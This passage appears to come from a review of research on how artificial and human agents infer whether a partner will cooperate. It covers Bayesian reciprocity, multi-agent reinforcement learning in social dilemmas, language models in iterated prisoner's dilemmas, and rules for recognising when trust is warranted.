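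The tournaments used only simulated players, so they offer no direct comparison with people, but other studies provide evidence that people make similar inferences. Quillien et al. (2023) had participants watch a partner make two choices that traded its own gain against someone else's, then predict its other choices. Across two studies with a total of 200 people, the predictions matched those of an ideal Bayesian observer. Participants also became angrier at partners who put less weight on their welfare, even when the total payoffs were the same. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) applied Bayesian updating to people's predictions in a similar task, with separate quantities for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt. Both papers support the idea that people infer a partner's motives from its choices, but neither tests whether people then care about a partner in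 proportion to their belief, which is the distinctive part of the Bayesian Reciprocator.

### Copying an estimate

A learner can use Bayes' rule without modelling motives at all. Bayesian tit-for-tat, which Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring to C or not to C*, introduced for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, describes its partner by two numbers. The partner cooperates with probability p if the other player cooperated in the previous round, and with probability q if the other player defected. Tit-for-tat is p = 1 and q = 0. The learner considers 121 combinations, with each number running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and starts by treating them all as equally likely. After each round it revises its belief:

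new P(p, q) ∝ old P(p, q) × P(partner's move | p, q)

The partner cooperates with probability pc + q(1 − c), where c is the learner's probability of cooperating in the previous round, p is the partner's probability of cooperating if the learner cooperated, and q is that probability if the learner defected. The learner then adopts the most probable p and q as its strategy for the next round.

A partner's first move strongly affects the learner's strategy. The learner starts with c = 0.5, so an opening cooperation has probability (p + q)/2, which is highest when p and q are both 1. The learner therefore becomes an unconditional cooperator if its partner cooperates first, and an unconditional defector if its partner defects. If two such learners both cooperate in the first round, they keep cooperating, and if both defect, they keep defecting. When their first moves differ, they wander between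 strategies. Patra and colleagues estimate that the pair gets about half the payoff of steady cooperation.

The rule also ignores whether the learner cooperated in the previous round, which the learner knows, and uses only the probability that it would. When c is 0.5, the partner's move provides evidence about the sum of p and q but not their difference, which distinguishes a reciprocator from someone who cooperates at random.

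Bayesian tit-for-tat nevertheless does well against many fixed strategies. In a two-player match, it earns more than its partner if the partner's p + q is above 1, however large the benefits of cooperation. Patra and colleagues explain that the learner behaves roughly like a player that cooperates half the time, so it receives more than it gives when its partner is more generous than that. In a large population, the same condition roughly determines whether it can resist invasion by a fixed strategy. When the benefit of a cooperative move was only twice its cost and each round counted for three quarters as much as the one before, q also had to be above about 0.25. Constant defectors have p + q = 0, but they can also fail to invade if players care enough about later rounds, because the learner often stops cooperating with them after the first round.

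A learner can earn more than its partner without finding the best response. Against someone who always cooperates, the learner usually cooperates too, although it would earn more by defecting. Patra and colleagues also tried a version that cooperated less than its estimate suggested. It resisted more strategies when the benefit was twice the cost, but it lost much of that advantage when the benefit was ten times the cost, because mutual cooperation was then worth more than occasional exploitation.

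*Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) extended the method to a shared resource that could be rich or depleted. Cooperation brought larger benefits in the rich state, and any defection there depleted the resource. The learner estimated a separate p and q for each state. It resisted many fixed strategies, especially those that were more selfish when the resource was rich, and it could raise cooperation and keep the resource rich for longer. How well it did depended on whether the resource's recovery required both players to cooperate, only one, or neither. Its success in raising cooperation also depended on the absence of tit-for-tat players from the population.

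The method is manageable with two states, but it needs another pair of numbers for each new state and learns nothing about one state from behaviour in another. The Bayesian Reciprocator can play a game it has never seen because it estimates how its partner values payoffs.

### Recognising cooperation and choosing it

An agent may correctly identify a cooperative partner and still defect. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae et al., 2026) separates recognizing a cooperative partner from cooperating with it. Its agents use active inference, a framework in which an agent chooses actions it expects to lead to outcomes it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. They played a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent received 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector received 5 and its partner 0. Each agent weighted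 its partner's payoff by a fixed number λ between 0 and 1, and its own by 1 − λ.

The learning agents estimated four traits of a partner: its general tendency to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocated, how consistently it acted, and its λ. Each agent held many guesses, each with a value for all four traits, and gave more weight to the guesses that had predicted the partner's moves. The agents came to infer a strongly positive tendency to cooperate in a partner with λ = 0.7 and a negative one in a partner with λ = 0.1. Their uncertainty shrank in both cases.

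Better knowledge of the partner changed behaviour only slightly. With the partner's λ fixed at 0.7, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated was:

| Agent's own λ | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| **0.3** | 11.7% | 13.7% |
| **0.4** | 46.9% | 52.8% |

Even the largest gain may not be due only to better predictions, because the learning agents also received a bonus for moves likely to reveal their partner's λ. When two agents with λ = 0 played each other, they never both cooperated in the same round, whether or not they could learn. Two learning agents with λ = 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds.

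The payoffs explain much of this. If p is the chance that the partner cooperates, an agent that looks only one round ahead has reason to cooperate when λ is above (1 + p)/5. That threshold is 0.2 if the partner is certain to defect and 0.4 if it is certain to cooperate. When λ is 0, cooperation isn't worthwhile whatever the agent believes about its partner, so the selfish agents' defection doesn't show how well they understood their partners.

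A selfish agent may still cooperate if it plans ahead and its partner reciprocates. Suppose it has just cooperated with a partner it knows plays tit-for-tat. Cooperating now and defecting in the next round earns it 3 + 5 points, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1. If it plans two rounds ahead, it should therefore cooperate first, and if it makes a new plan every round, it will keep cooperating. Albarracin and colleagues found that, at λ = 0.3, planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised an agent's cooperation with tit-for-tat from 47% to 95% and its average payoff from 2.37 to 2.93. Longer planning slightly reduced cooperation when the agent played partners like itself, whose next moves depended little on its own moves.

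An agent can be exploited if its concern for a partner does not depend on how that partner behaves. An agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner that defected throughout, and earned about 5 points less per round than the partner. It could detect that it was being exploited, but it could not withdraw because λ was fixed. In the Bayesian Reciprocator, the weight on a partner's payoff is itself a belief, and it falls as evidence of the partner's selfishness builds up.

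### Partners whose intentions change

All these learners assume that a partner's type stays the same. *Neurocomputational mechanisms involved in adaptation to fluctuating intentions of others* (Philippe, Janet and colleagues, 2024) examines how people cope when it changes. Thirty-one participants each chose between a red card and a black one in 163 trials while in a brain scanner. They won money whenever their colour matched another player's. They believed this player was a person, but it was a program that predicted their next choice from their last two choices and outcomes. After five random trials, the program alternated without warning between trying to avoid a match for 13 trials and trying to make one for 10.

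If the program predicted that a participant would choose red with probability 0.8, it chose red 80% of the time in cooperative blocks and 20% of the time in competitive ones. As with the bandits that reacted to an agent's plans, someone who chose at random would have learned nothing about whether the program was cooperating or competing.

Participants won 60% of cooperative trials and 44% of competitive ones. They repeated their previous colour more often when the program had seemed cooperative, either by keeping its colour after they won or by changing it after they lost. This effect was about 5 percentage points for each of the last two such observations, and absent for the one before. Their results did not improve over successive blocks, so they had evidently not worked out the schedule.

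Philippe and colleagues compared several kinds of model as explanations of these choices:

- simple habits, such as win-stay, lose-switch;
- ordinary reinforcement learning;
- a Bayesian learner that looked for sequences in the other player's choices;
- "influence" models, which also consider how one's own choices will affect the other player's;
- a Bayesian model that simulates the other player's learning.

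The last two models each had cooperative, competitive and mixed versions. The mixed influence model, which won the comparison, runs a cooperative and a competitive "expert" side by side. The experts differ only in whether they predict that the other player will move towards the participant's choices or away from them. A controller uses the difference in the experts' reliability to estimate the probability that the other player is cooperating, and weights their outputs accordingly. After a correction for chance, the probability that this model was the most common among the participants was 0.98.

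That figure ranks the model against competing models, but it does not show that the strategy was a good one. Given the block lengths, participants won about 51% of trials overall, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The controller's measure of reliability may also be a poor one to copy. It is the strength of an expert's preference for one card over the other, so an expert can count as reliable just by having a strong preference. An artificial learner could instead weight each expert by how well it had predicted the partner's recent moves, as Bayes' rule would.

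An artificial learner can allow for change by assuming that its partner switches type with some probability h before each round. If b is its current belief that the partner is cooperative, it first computes

b′ = (1 − h)b + h(1 − b)

and then updates b′ on the next move in the usual way. In the earlier example, where a cooperative partner cooperates 90% of the time and a competitive one 30%, five cooperative moves brought the odds to 243 to 1. With h = 0.1, which suits blocks of about ten rounds, they bring the odds to only 17 to 1. It then takes one defection instead of three to make the learner think that its partner is more likely to be competitive.

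A short memory helps the learner notice a betrayal quickly, but it also makes the learner quick to suspect a loyal partner that defects by accident. It suits partners whose intentions change. The Bayesian Reciprocator forgives a defection after long cooperation, which suits partners whose types are fixed and whose moves are noisy. The first defection looks the same whether it is an accident or a change of intention. The moves after it are more informative, because an accident is usually followed by renewed cooperation and a change of intention by more defections. In the example, one further cooperative move raises the learner's belief that its partner is cooperative from 46% to 73%.

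The participants' memory of about two trials is therefore a poor guide to the right setting for a machine. At their average win rates, a learner that counted only wins and losses would need nearly 60 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1 about the program's intentions, several times the length of a block. Forgetting faster would not solve that problem, but more predictable choices would, as they did with the bandits. If the program expected red with probability 0.9, a participant who chose red would win 90% of the time in one mode and 10% in the other, and two wins in a row would bring the odds to 81 to 1. How quickly a learner should discount old evidence depends on how often partners change and on how much it learns from each new round, which it can partly control. The learner could also estimate h itself, though it would have to observe several changes before the estimate was useful.

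## Training neural networks against varied partners

The Bayesian Reciprocator could recognise its rivals because its designers had listed the possible types and specified how each would behave. A neural network with memory does not need such a list. It receives the history of play round by round, and training adjusts its weights so that it retains what helps it earn more. If some partners reward cooperation and others exploit it, a network that uses the history to tell them apart will do better than one that ignores the history. Researchers call it in-context inference when a network adapts to a partner within one episode, using the history so far and without changing its weights. Whether a network learns to do this depends largely on the partners it meets in training.

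### Why self-play is not enough

Self-play, in which a network trains against copies of itself, has produced very strong players of Go and other zero-sum games. It tends to fail in social dilemmas, and Baker (2020) explains why in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*. In Baker's iterated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 points and the other player loses 2. The game ends with probability 0.1 after each round, so it lasts ten rounds on average.

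Defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating in any single round, so a new network and its partner, which learns in the same way, both soon learn to defect. After that, all histories look the same, and remembering them doesn't help.

Suppose instead that half of the partners always defect and half play tit-for-tat. The expected points per game are then:

| Strategy | Against a constant defector | Against tit-for-tat | Average |
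|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **Cooperate first, then copy the partner** | −2 | 20 | 9 |

A network trained with this mixture benefits from remembering what its partner did. A designer can easily write such partners for the prisoner's dilemma, but writing them is much harder for a game in which cooperating takes hundreds of movements. Baker instead let the partners learn and varied their goals.

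### Random stakes in a partner's reward

The method, randomized uncertain social preferences, adds three steps to ordinary training and one to testing:

1. At the start of each episode, a program divides the agents into random groups, some of which may have only one member.
2. For each agent, the program draws random weights for the rewards of everyone in its group, including its own, and scales them to add up to one. The agent trains on the weighted sum of those rewards.
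3. Each agent receives a noisy reading of all these weights and is told how noisy each reading is. The amount of noise varies from agent to agent and from weight to weight.
4. In testing, the agents play the original game. Each receives only its own reward, and its readings say so accurately.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that cooperates loses 2 points and its partner gains 4. If the agent puts weight w on its partner's reward and 1 − w on its own, it benefits from cooperating in a single round when 4w > 2(1 − w), or w > 1/3. With two agents, this happens in three episodes out of eight. Some partners therefore have an immediate reason to cooperate and others do not, which is the variety that self-play lacks.

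The noise gives the agents a reason to watch each other. An agent with a poor reading does not know how much it gains from its partner's success. Its partner may have a better reading, and if so, the partner's moves are evidence of how far the two share rewards. If the partner cooperates, the two probably share rewards, so it is worth cooperating in return.

Baker checked this explanation by changing the noise. When both agents received identical readings, neither could learn anything about the weights from the other, and they ended up always defecting. When they received separate readings with the same amount of noise, they cooperated with each other but often also with a partner that always defected. Strong reciprocity appeared only when the agents' separate readings also had different amounts of noise.

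The networks could see both players' last moves and the round number, but not when the game would end. When tested in the original game, these agents cooperated with each other, whereas agents trained only on their own rewards always defected. The cooperating agents defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they were not simply generous to everyone. Agents trained with more noise cooperated sooner. Reciprocity never appeared when agents shared rewards almost equally and had no noise, even though Baker counted a network as reciprocal in that comparison if it defected just once more against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator.

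Giving each agent a 10% chance of being replaced by an earlier version of itself during training also made reciprocity much more stable. Earlier versions play differently from the current one, so they preserve some variety after the current agents have come to play in a similar way.

These agents were told that they had no stake in their partner's reward, and they had learned in training to cooperate anyway. Only the difference in how they treated the two fixed partners came from evidence within the game. Their behaviour resembles tit-for-tat more than a best response, since they would have earned more by always defecting against the constant cooperator. Baker also mentions that agents generally did better when they were told in testing that their readings were very uncertain, even though the readings were correct, so their behaviour still depended partly on that cue.

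### Reputation and teams

Baker next had three agents play in random pairs while the remaining agent watched. Each agent had an identity code of 16 random numbers, redrawn every episode, so that the others could tell it apart.

In the hold-out test, a trained agent watched until the last round and then faced a partner it had never played. The partner had either always defected or always cooperated, and the agent usually did the same. Agents trained only on their own rewards, or without noise, never learned to do this.

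The prior-rapport test was harder. Agent A first played a few rounds with agent B, another trained agent. B next played a constant defector, and then A played both of them. Ideally, A would cooperate with B and defect against the defector. A did cooperate more with B, by up to 60% in some training runs, but it was far from perfect at telling the two apart. Agents learned to do this only if they had trained with noise and had often met past versions of themselves. The test may be hard partly because B had good reason to defect against the defector, and an observer that only counts defections would wrongly rate B as less cooperative. The Bayesian Reciprocator avoids that error by inferring what information B had at the time.

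In later experiments, Baker let some weights be negative, so that an agent could gain from another's loss. This made reputation emerge much more reliably, presumably because the agents could then lose more by misjudging a partner.

The method also produced teams. In a five-player game, each player could name a partner or sit out. Two players who named each other earned 2 points each, while a player whose choice was not returned lost 2. Agents trained on their own rewards formed no teams and earned nothing, but agents trained with random sharing formed pairs that often lasted the whole episode. In a physical simulation with three agents and enough food for two, up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on one agent, which shows that the other two had teamed up. Agents trained in fixed teams still did better, and learning to form teams took millions of episodes.

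Random sharing also raised the group's total reward in two gridworlds about shared resources, but the noise made no difference there. In one of them, Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears away waste. A group can do well in such a game if its members are simply willing to help, so a high total reward does not show that they can tell a helper from a free-rider.

### A pool of unfamiliar strategies

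In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) left the agents' rewards unchanged and varied their partners directly. Each learner spent half of its 100-round episodes with another learner and half with a fixed strategy, and it was not told which kind of partner it had. Each fixed strategy was defined by five random probabilities: one for cooperating in the first round, and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

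Each player got 1 point per round if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and its partner lost 1. Cooperating therefore earned a player 1 point less than defecting, whatever its partner did, while the partner's cooperation added 2 points. Looking only one round ahead, a player should cooperate if doing so raises the partner's probability of cooperating next time by more than 0.5. When two probabilities are chosen at random, the first exceeds the second by that much only one time in eight. Defection was thus the best response to most of the fixed partners, and the learner had to find the exceptions by watching how its partner responded.

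Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods, both using a recurrent network with 128 memory units. One was A2C, as in the friend-or-foe gridworld. The other, predictive policy improvement, trains the network to predict the coming moves and rewards. The agent then uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds of play after each possible action, and shifts probability towards actions that turn out well:

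new probability of an action ∝ predicted probability × exp(β × simulated value)

Here β sets the weight of the simulated value. With either method, the learners learned to cooperate with each other. They also adapted to the fixed strategies within an episode, and mostly defected against those that did not reciprocate.

Weis and colleagues then tested two changes separately. The first removed the fixed strategies from training. The second kept them but told the learner who its partner was, giving it the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy or a blank label for another learner. Both changes led to mutual defection. The second result is more surprising, because the learner had gained accurate information and lost nothing. It happened because of how adaptive agents exploit each other.

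### How mutual extortion led to cooperation

An agent that adapts to its partner can be steered by a partner that knows it will adapt. Game theorists call one form of this extortion: a player arranges its responses so that the other player's best option is to cooperate on unequal terms. With the payoffs used by Weis and colleagues, the following rule does so:

| Previous round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating |
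|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 80% |
| **Only the extortioner cooperated** | 30% |
| **Only the partner cooperated** | 50% |
| **Both defected** | 0% |

Against an extortioner, a partner that always defects soon ends up in mutual defection and earns nothing. A partner that always cooperates earns about 0.43 points per round, while the extortioner earns 1.29. No other strategy gives the partner more, so an agent that looks for its best response will accept the 0.43. A partner that always defects is immune to extortion because it does not look for a best response.

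Weis and colleagues trained neural networks in stages instead of using a written rule. They first trained a network against only the fixed strategies, and it learned to find the best response within an episode. They then froze its weights and trained a new network against it. The new network learned to make the frozen one cooperate while taking more than an equal share. With predictive policy improvement, the new network scored about 0.9 points per round. With A2C, it scored about 1.25, more than the 1 point from steady mutual cooperation, though its irregular play looked less like ordinary extortion.

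Finally, they paired two exploiters and let both keep learning. If both followed the rule in the table, they would eventually defect in the same round and then never cooperate again. Either could do better by cooperating in every round, which earns 0.43 against the other's rule instead of nothing. Each therefore pushes the other towards cooperation. In the experiments, cooperation first rose within episodes, and training then reinforced the more cooperative play, but some pairs trained with A2C later fell back into mutual defection.

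In the mixed pool, all of this happens at once. The fixed strategies keep every learner adaptive, which leaves it open to pressure from other learners. Labeling each fixed strategy with a description removes the need to adapt, because the learner can use the description to choose its response. It can also learn a separate rule for the other learners, whose labels are blank. Its episodes with them then amount to ordinary self-play, which leads to mutual defection.

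This route to cooperation requires both sides to keep learning. If an agent stops learning while its partner continues to train against it, the partner can exploit it, as with the frozen network. The fixed strategies also looked back only one round, so none could build up a good record over many rounds and then betray the learner.

Earlier methods assumed more about the partner. In *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021) had agents adapt by updating their weights after each batch of games. During training, an agent accounted for how its current play would affect both its own later updates and its partner's. To do this, it needed its partner's weights or an estimate of them. In a simple zero-sum game, an agent that ignored its partner's learning performed worse the longer it trained. By contrast, the networks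 of Weis and colleagues learned to influence their partners without any formula for how those partners learn.

### Histories and identity labels

An identity label can also harm cooperation when it gives no information about strategy. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents that chose their partners for the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent saw a candidate's last one, five or ten moves. In half of the settings, it also saw the candidate's permanent ID number.

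Without the numbers, the length of the history did not significantly affect the final level of cooperation. With the numbers and only one past move, the share of meetings in which both cooperated fell below 0.3. With five or ten past moves, the share was above 0.5 and the numbers had no clear effect.

Son and colleagues explain this by how much each side has to learn. A defector can pick out one cooperative victim by its number and needs to learn only how to treat that victim, while a cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn separately which numbers to retaliate against. A longer history lets the cooperator apply one rule to everyone, defecting against those whose records contain defections.

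Longer histories also helped defectors at first. A defector that sees only one cooperative move can't tell an unconditional cooperator from an agent that retaliates. Over ten moves, the retaliator's record probably includes some defections, so the defector can avoid it and exploit the unconditional cooperator instead. Without identity numbers, cooperation spread within the first 50,000 rounds when agents saw one move, but peaked only after roughly 100,000 when they saw five or ten.

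In other experiments, the agents met random neighbours in a network and could not choose their partners. Agents with many neighbours mostly ended up defecting. Retaliation can teach a defector to cooperate, but only if the defector keeps meeting agents that retaliate, which happens less consistently when partners change often.

Labels can be useful. Baker's agents needed identity codes to connect an agent they had watched with the one they later met. Those codes changed every episode, so the agents could use them to organise evidence within an episode but couldn't reuse what they had learned about a code in the next. By contrast, the agents studied by Son and colleagues could learn a fixed response to a particular number, and those studied by Weis and colleagues could read off their partner's strategy without observing the partner. A designer who wants a network to infer what its partner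 is like should therefore give it identity codes that link observations of the same partner and carry no other information.

### Building in a model of the partner

A designer can also give the network a separate component that predicts the partner's behavior. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes HOP, which combines inverse planning with learning. For each partner, HOP assigns probabilities to a short list of goals, such as hunting a stag or hunting a hare. It updates these probabilities after every step, using a neural network that learns how agents move when they pursue each goal. To choose an action, HOP samples possible goals for its partners and searches ahead for the best response.

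HOP also carries its belief from one episode to the next:

new starting belief in a goal = α × old starting belief + (1 − α) × (1 if the partner pursued that goal last time, otherwise 0)

If α is 0.8 and HOP starts with a 90% belief that a partner hunts stags, three episodes of hare hunting lower it to 46%. Within an episode, the belief can change much faster as HOP observes where the partner goes.

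Huang and colleagues tested it in two kinds of four-player game. In the stag hunt, a stag was worth 10 points, split among the hunters who caught it together, and a hare was worth 1. In the snowdrift game, clearing a drift gave every player 6 points and cost 4, split among those who cleared it. A player gains most when others clear the drift, but clearing it alone is still better than leaving it. The best response to defectors is therefore to defect in the stag hunt and cooperate in the snowdrift game.

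Each agent played 2,400 steps with three unfamiliar partners of the same kind, and the last 600 steps counted. The scores run from 0 for the worst method in the comparison to 1 for an oracle. These are the results with partners that always cooperated or always defected, using the version of the stag hunt with a single stag:

| Agent | Stag hunt, cooperators | Stag hunt, defectors | Snowdrift, cooperators | Snowdrift, defectors |
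|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HOP** | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| **HOP without goals** | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| **Network trained on its own reward** | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| **Network trained on shared reward** | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The network trained on its own reward had learned to hunt hares, which was ideal among defectors but poor among cooperators. Its score of 1.00 reflects a habit that happened to suit its partners. HOP did not have the top score in every column, but none of its scores were very low, as one would expect from an agent that adjusts to its partners.

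HOP had trained only in self-play. It began the stag hunt predicting that everyone would go for the stag, as its copies had done, and corrected this after meeting defectors. Self-play was enough because the designers had built in the ability to infer goals, so the network only had to learn how players pursuing each goal behave. But the designers had to define the goals for each game in advance. The agents could also keep updating their weights during the test, so the scores do not separate the effect of inference from that of memory.

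*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) shows when it helps to predict a partner's goal. In the experiment, two agents competed for food on a grid where each could see only nearby squares. One learner used its past observations to map where its opponent was probably heading. The other was a deep Q-learner without this map.

In settings where both learners trained reliably on a map with seven scattered pieces of food, the learner with the prediction component collected 95–99.9% of an equal share against the opponent it had trained with, compared with 77–88% for the plain learner. When Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the predictions in the test with the poorest visibility, the score of the learner with the component fell from 3.33 pieces to 2.23, below the plain learner's. The component helped little against an opponent that followed the learner around, because that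 opponent's movements were already predictable from the learner's own. In settings where the plain learner trained badly, much of the component's benefit came from steadier training and remained when they blanked out the predictions.

The plain learner had no record of past observations, so it lacked both memory and a model of its opponent. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an explicit model does better than a recurrent network given the same history. The experiment also had only three runs per setting, and the opponent was always a rival. Weis and colleagues come closer to comparing explicit modelling with memory alone, since their two methods used similar recurrent networks and only one made explicit predictions. Both learned to adapt to unfamiliar partners and to cooperate. The predictive method was more stable when two exploiters met, but it differed from the other method,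 A2C, in several other ways.

Larger games would test all these designs better. Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games, has separate scenarios for evaluating trained agents. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) used it to train agents on games ranging from the prisoner's dilemma to a seven-player version of Cleanup, in which players can remove each other from play for 50 steps. An agent can recognize cooperation from a single move in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Cleanup it has to judge from long sequences of movement whether another player is contributing.

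### Language models in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Language models are trained very differently, on text that includes discussions of tit-for-tat and the prisoner's dilemma. They can also use a history of play in the prompt without further training. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered them in a tournament against 240 strategies that researchers had devised over the decades. Games lasted either 50 rounds or a random number of rounds, and each pairing played 20 times.

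The models did about as well as the best classical strategies, or better. They tended to cooperate first, retaliate and forgive. However, Singh and colleagues emphasise wins and the gap between the two players' scores. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match, so these measures favour players that exploit others over players that build steady cooperation. The models also won more slowly against adaptive strategies.

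In a second experiment, the partner changed strategy in the middle of the game. The reported averages after one such switch were:

| Player | Rounds to recover | Cooperative moves | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 5.4 | 62.3% | 3.76 |
| **Language model** | 3.7 | 66.8% | 4.01 |

The paper is inconsistent about this result. Its introduction describes the models as slower to adapt than people, but the table shows them as faster. The text also reports more cooperation from people after the switch, which again contradicts the table. Only ten people took part. The reported payoff of 4.01 is also impossible if it is an average per round. With 3 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for a lone defector, a player that cooperates 66.8% of the time can average at most 3.66. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models adapt faster than people.

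The models changed their behavior quickly, but the change itself was less impressive. When a cooperative partner began to defect, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then gradually recovered, although the best response to a partner that keeps defecting is to stop cooperating altogether.

How often a model cooperates can depend as much on the model as on its partner's behaviour. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and depended more on the company that made the model than on its size or reasoning ability. Cooperation fell across successive generations of OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known length of ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time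 up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth.

GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. This may protect it from defectors, but it doesn't show that the model recognises them, because it treats cooperators the same way. Unconditional cooperation doesn't show recognition either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds the models could see. In the prisoner's dilemma without step-by-step reasoning, three of the models cooperated almost every time, however many rounds they saw. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round, 59% when it saw ten and 25% when it saw eighty. A longer history gives a model more evidence, but also more past defections to react to.

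*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), by researchers at Columbia University and MQube Cognition, examines whether a model's choices follow from a judgement about its partner. A 14-billion-parameter model played 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed opponents, and could see the last ten rounds. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers asked it one multiple-choice question about which opponent it faced and another about its next move, and measured the probability it gave to each answer.

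The model's belief about its opponent generally settled before its choice of move did. The belief settled 29% of the way through the reasoning against a constant defector, 40% against a constant cooperator, and 88% against tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, the model was wrong in almost half of the rounds. In 95% of those wrong answers, it had held the right belief earlier in the same reasoning.

The model did not always need a correct belief about its opponent to play well. It identified the random opponent only about a quarter of the time, yet gave the best move a probability of 0.87, because defecting is the best response to a random player and the model tended to defect when unsure. The same tendency hurt its play against tit-for-tat, which defected in return. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly misidentified tit-for-tat as a constant defector.

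After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat and a constant defector have the same visible record, so an agent could not tell them apart by reasoning about that record more carefully. The agent could tell them apart by cooperating once, because tit-for-tat would cooperate in the following round and a constant defector would not.

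## Learning when and whom to trust

An agent that cooperates once to find out whether its partner plays tit-for-tat will take a loss if the partner always defects, so the test requires a small amount of trust. If the agent never takes this risk, it will not learn which partners would have reciprocated, but taking it with everyone means losing to every defector it meets.

To trust well, an agent has to recognise situations that call for trust, be willing to trust, and choose the right partners. It can do one of these without the others. For example, an agent that hands its goods to every passing van driver is willing to trust but does not choose whom to trust.

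### Which situations call for trust

Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Recognizing Situations that Demand Trust*, gave robots a rule for telling from a payoff table whether an interaction calls for trust. They call the player that takes the risk the trustor, and the player it relies on the trustee. The rule has five conditions:

1. The trustee does not act before the trustor.
2. If the trustor takes the trusting action, its payoff depends on the trustee by more than a set amount.
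3. If the trustor takes its other action, its payoff depends on the trustee by less than a set amount.
4. The trustor does best if it trusts and the trustee honours that trust, less well if it does not trust, and worst if it trusts and the trustee lets it down.
5. The trustor considers it likely enough that the trustee will honour the trust.

Only the last condition concerns the particular partner. The others describe the situation, and the offer from the stranger with the van meets them all. The stranger cannot deliver or keep the goods until the agent hands them over. Accepting earns the agent 10 points or 0, a difference of 10, while declining earns 4 either way. The payoffs are also in the required order (10 > 4 > 0). With both set amounts at 6, the value Wagner and Arkin used in their examples, the rule classifies the offer as one that calls for trust. The agent should then accept only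 if the stranger is at least 40% likely to deliver.

A single round of the prisoner's dilemma fails the test. In Wagner and Arkin's version, a player that defects gets 12 points or 4 depending on what its partner does, so it has no safe alternative to cooperating. They call it a borderline case and suggest that slightly different payoffs and thresholds would let it pass. But it would still fail the fourth condition, because in every prisoner's dilemma a player earns more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with one.

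Repeating the game can change whether cooperation requires trust. In Baker's repeated version, an agent that plays tit-for-tat earns 20 points against another tit-for-tat player and loses 2 against a constant defector. An agent that always defects earns 4 and 0 against the same opponents. These payoffs satisfy the conditions for trust, so cooperating on the first move requires trust in this version.

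The robot does not learn any of this. Wagner and Arkin derived the rule from a definition of trust and chose the thresholds arbitrarily. The robot needs a complete table of its own payoffs but not the trustee's, because the rule measures only how much the trustor's payoff depends on what the trustee does.

Wagner and Robinette, in *Towards Robots that Trust*, compared the rule with people's judgements. Each of 128 participants read twelve short stories about Alice and Bob and said whether one character's decision showed trust in the other. They agreed with the rule 92.8% of the time when it predicted trust, but only 66.4% when it did not. Agreement was lowest, at 35.9%, for stories in which one character's reward depended entirely on how well the other performed. The rule predicts no trust in these stories because both of that character's choices carry the same risk, leaving no safe alternative.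 Many participants evidently thought of trust as confidence in somebody, which does not require a decision.

### When trusting pays

The trust game lets an experimenter vary how much a trustor stands to gain. The trustor starts with 1 unit of money and sends a fraction x of it to the trustee. The experimenter multiplies this amount by a factor g, often 3, and the trustee returns a fraction ω of what it received. The trustor ends up with

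1 − x + ωgx

and therefore gains from sending money only if ωg is above 1. If the trustee returns half of a tripled investment, the trustor gets back 1.5 for every 1 it sent.

In a single anonymous round, a self-interested trustee returns nothing, and a trustor that expects this sends nothing. *Decoding trust* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), however, cites experiments in which people in the trustor role sent 50% of their money on average and trustees returned 37% of what they received. If the money sent is tripled, trustors get back 1.11 for every 1 they send. Trusting everybody would earn a trustor little at that rate, so it would have much to gain from choosing its partners well.

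Suppose the amount a trustor sends is tripled, and its partner returns half of the tripled amount with probability p and otherwise returns nothing. The trustor can expect to get back 1.5p for every 1 it sends, so it gains on average only if p is above two thirds. A partner that is 60% likely to be honest is therefore not worth trusting here, although 60% would be enough to accept the offer of the van.

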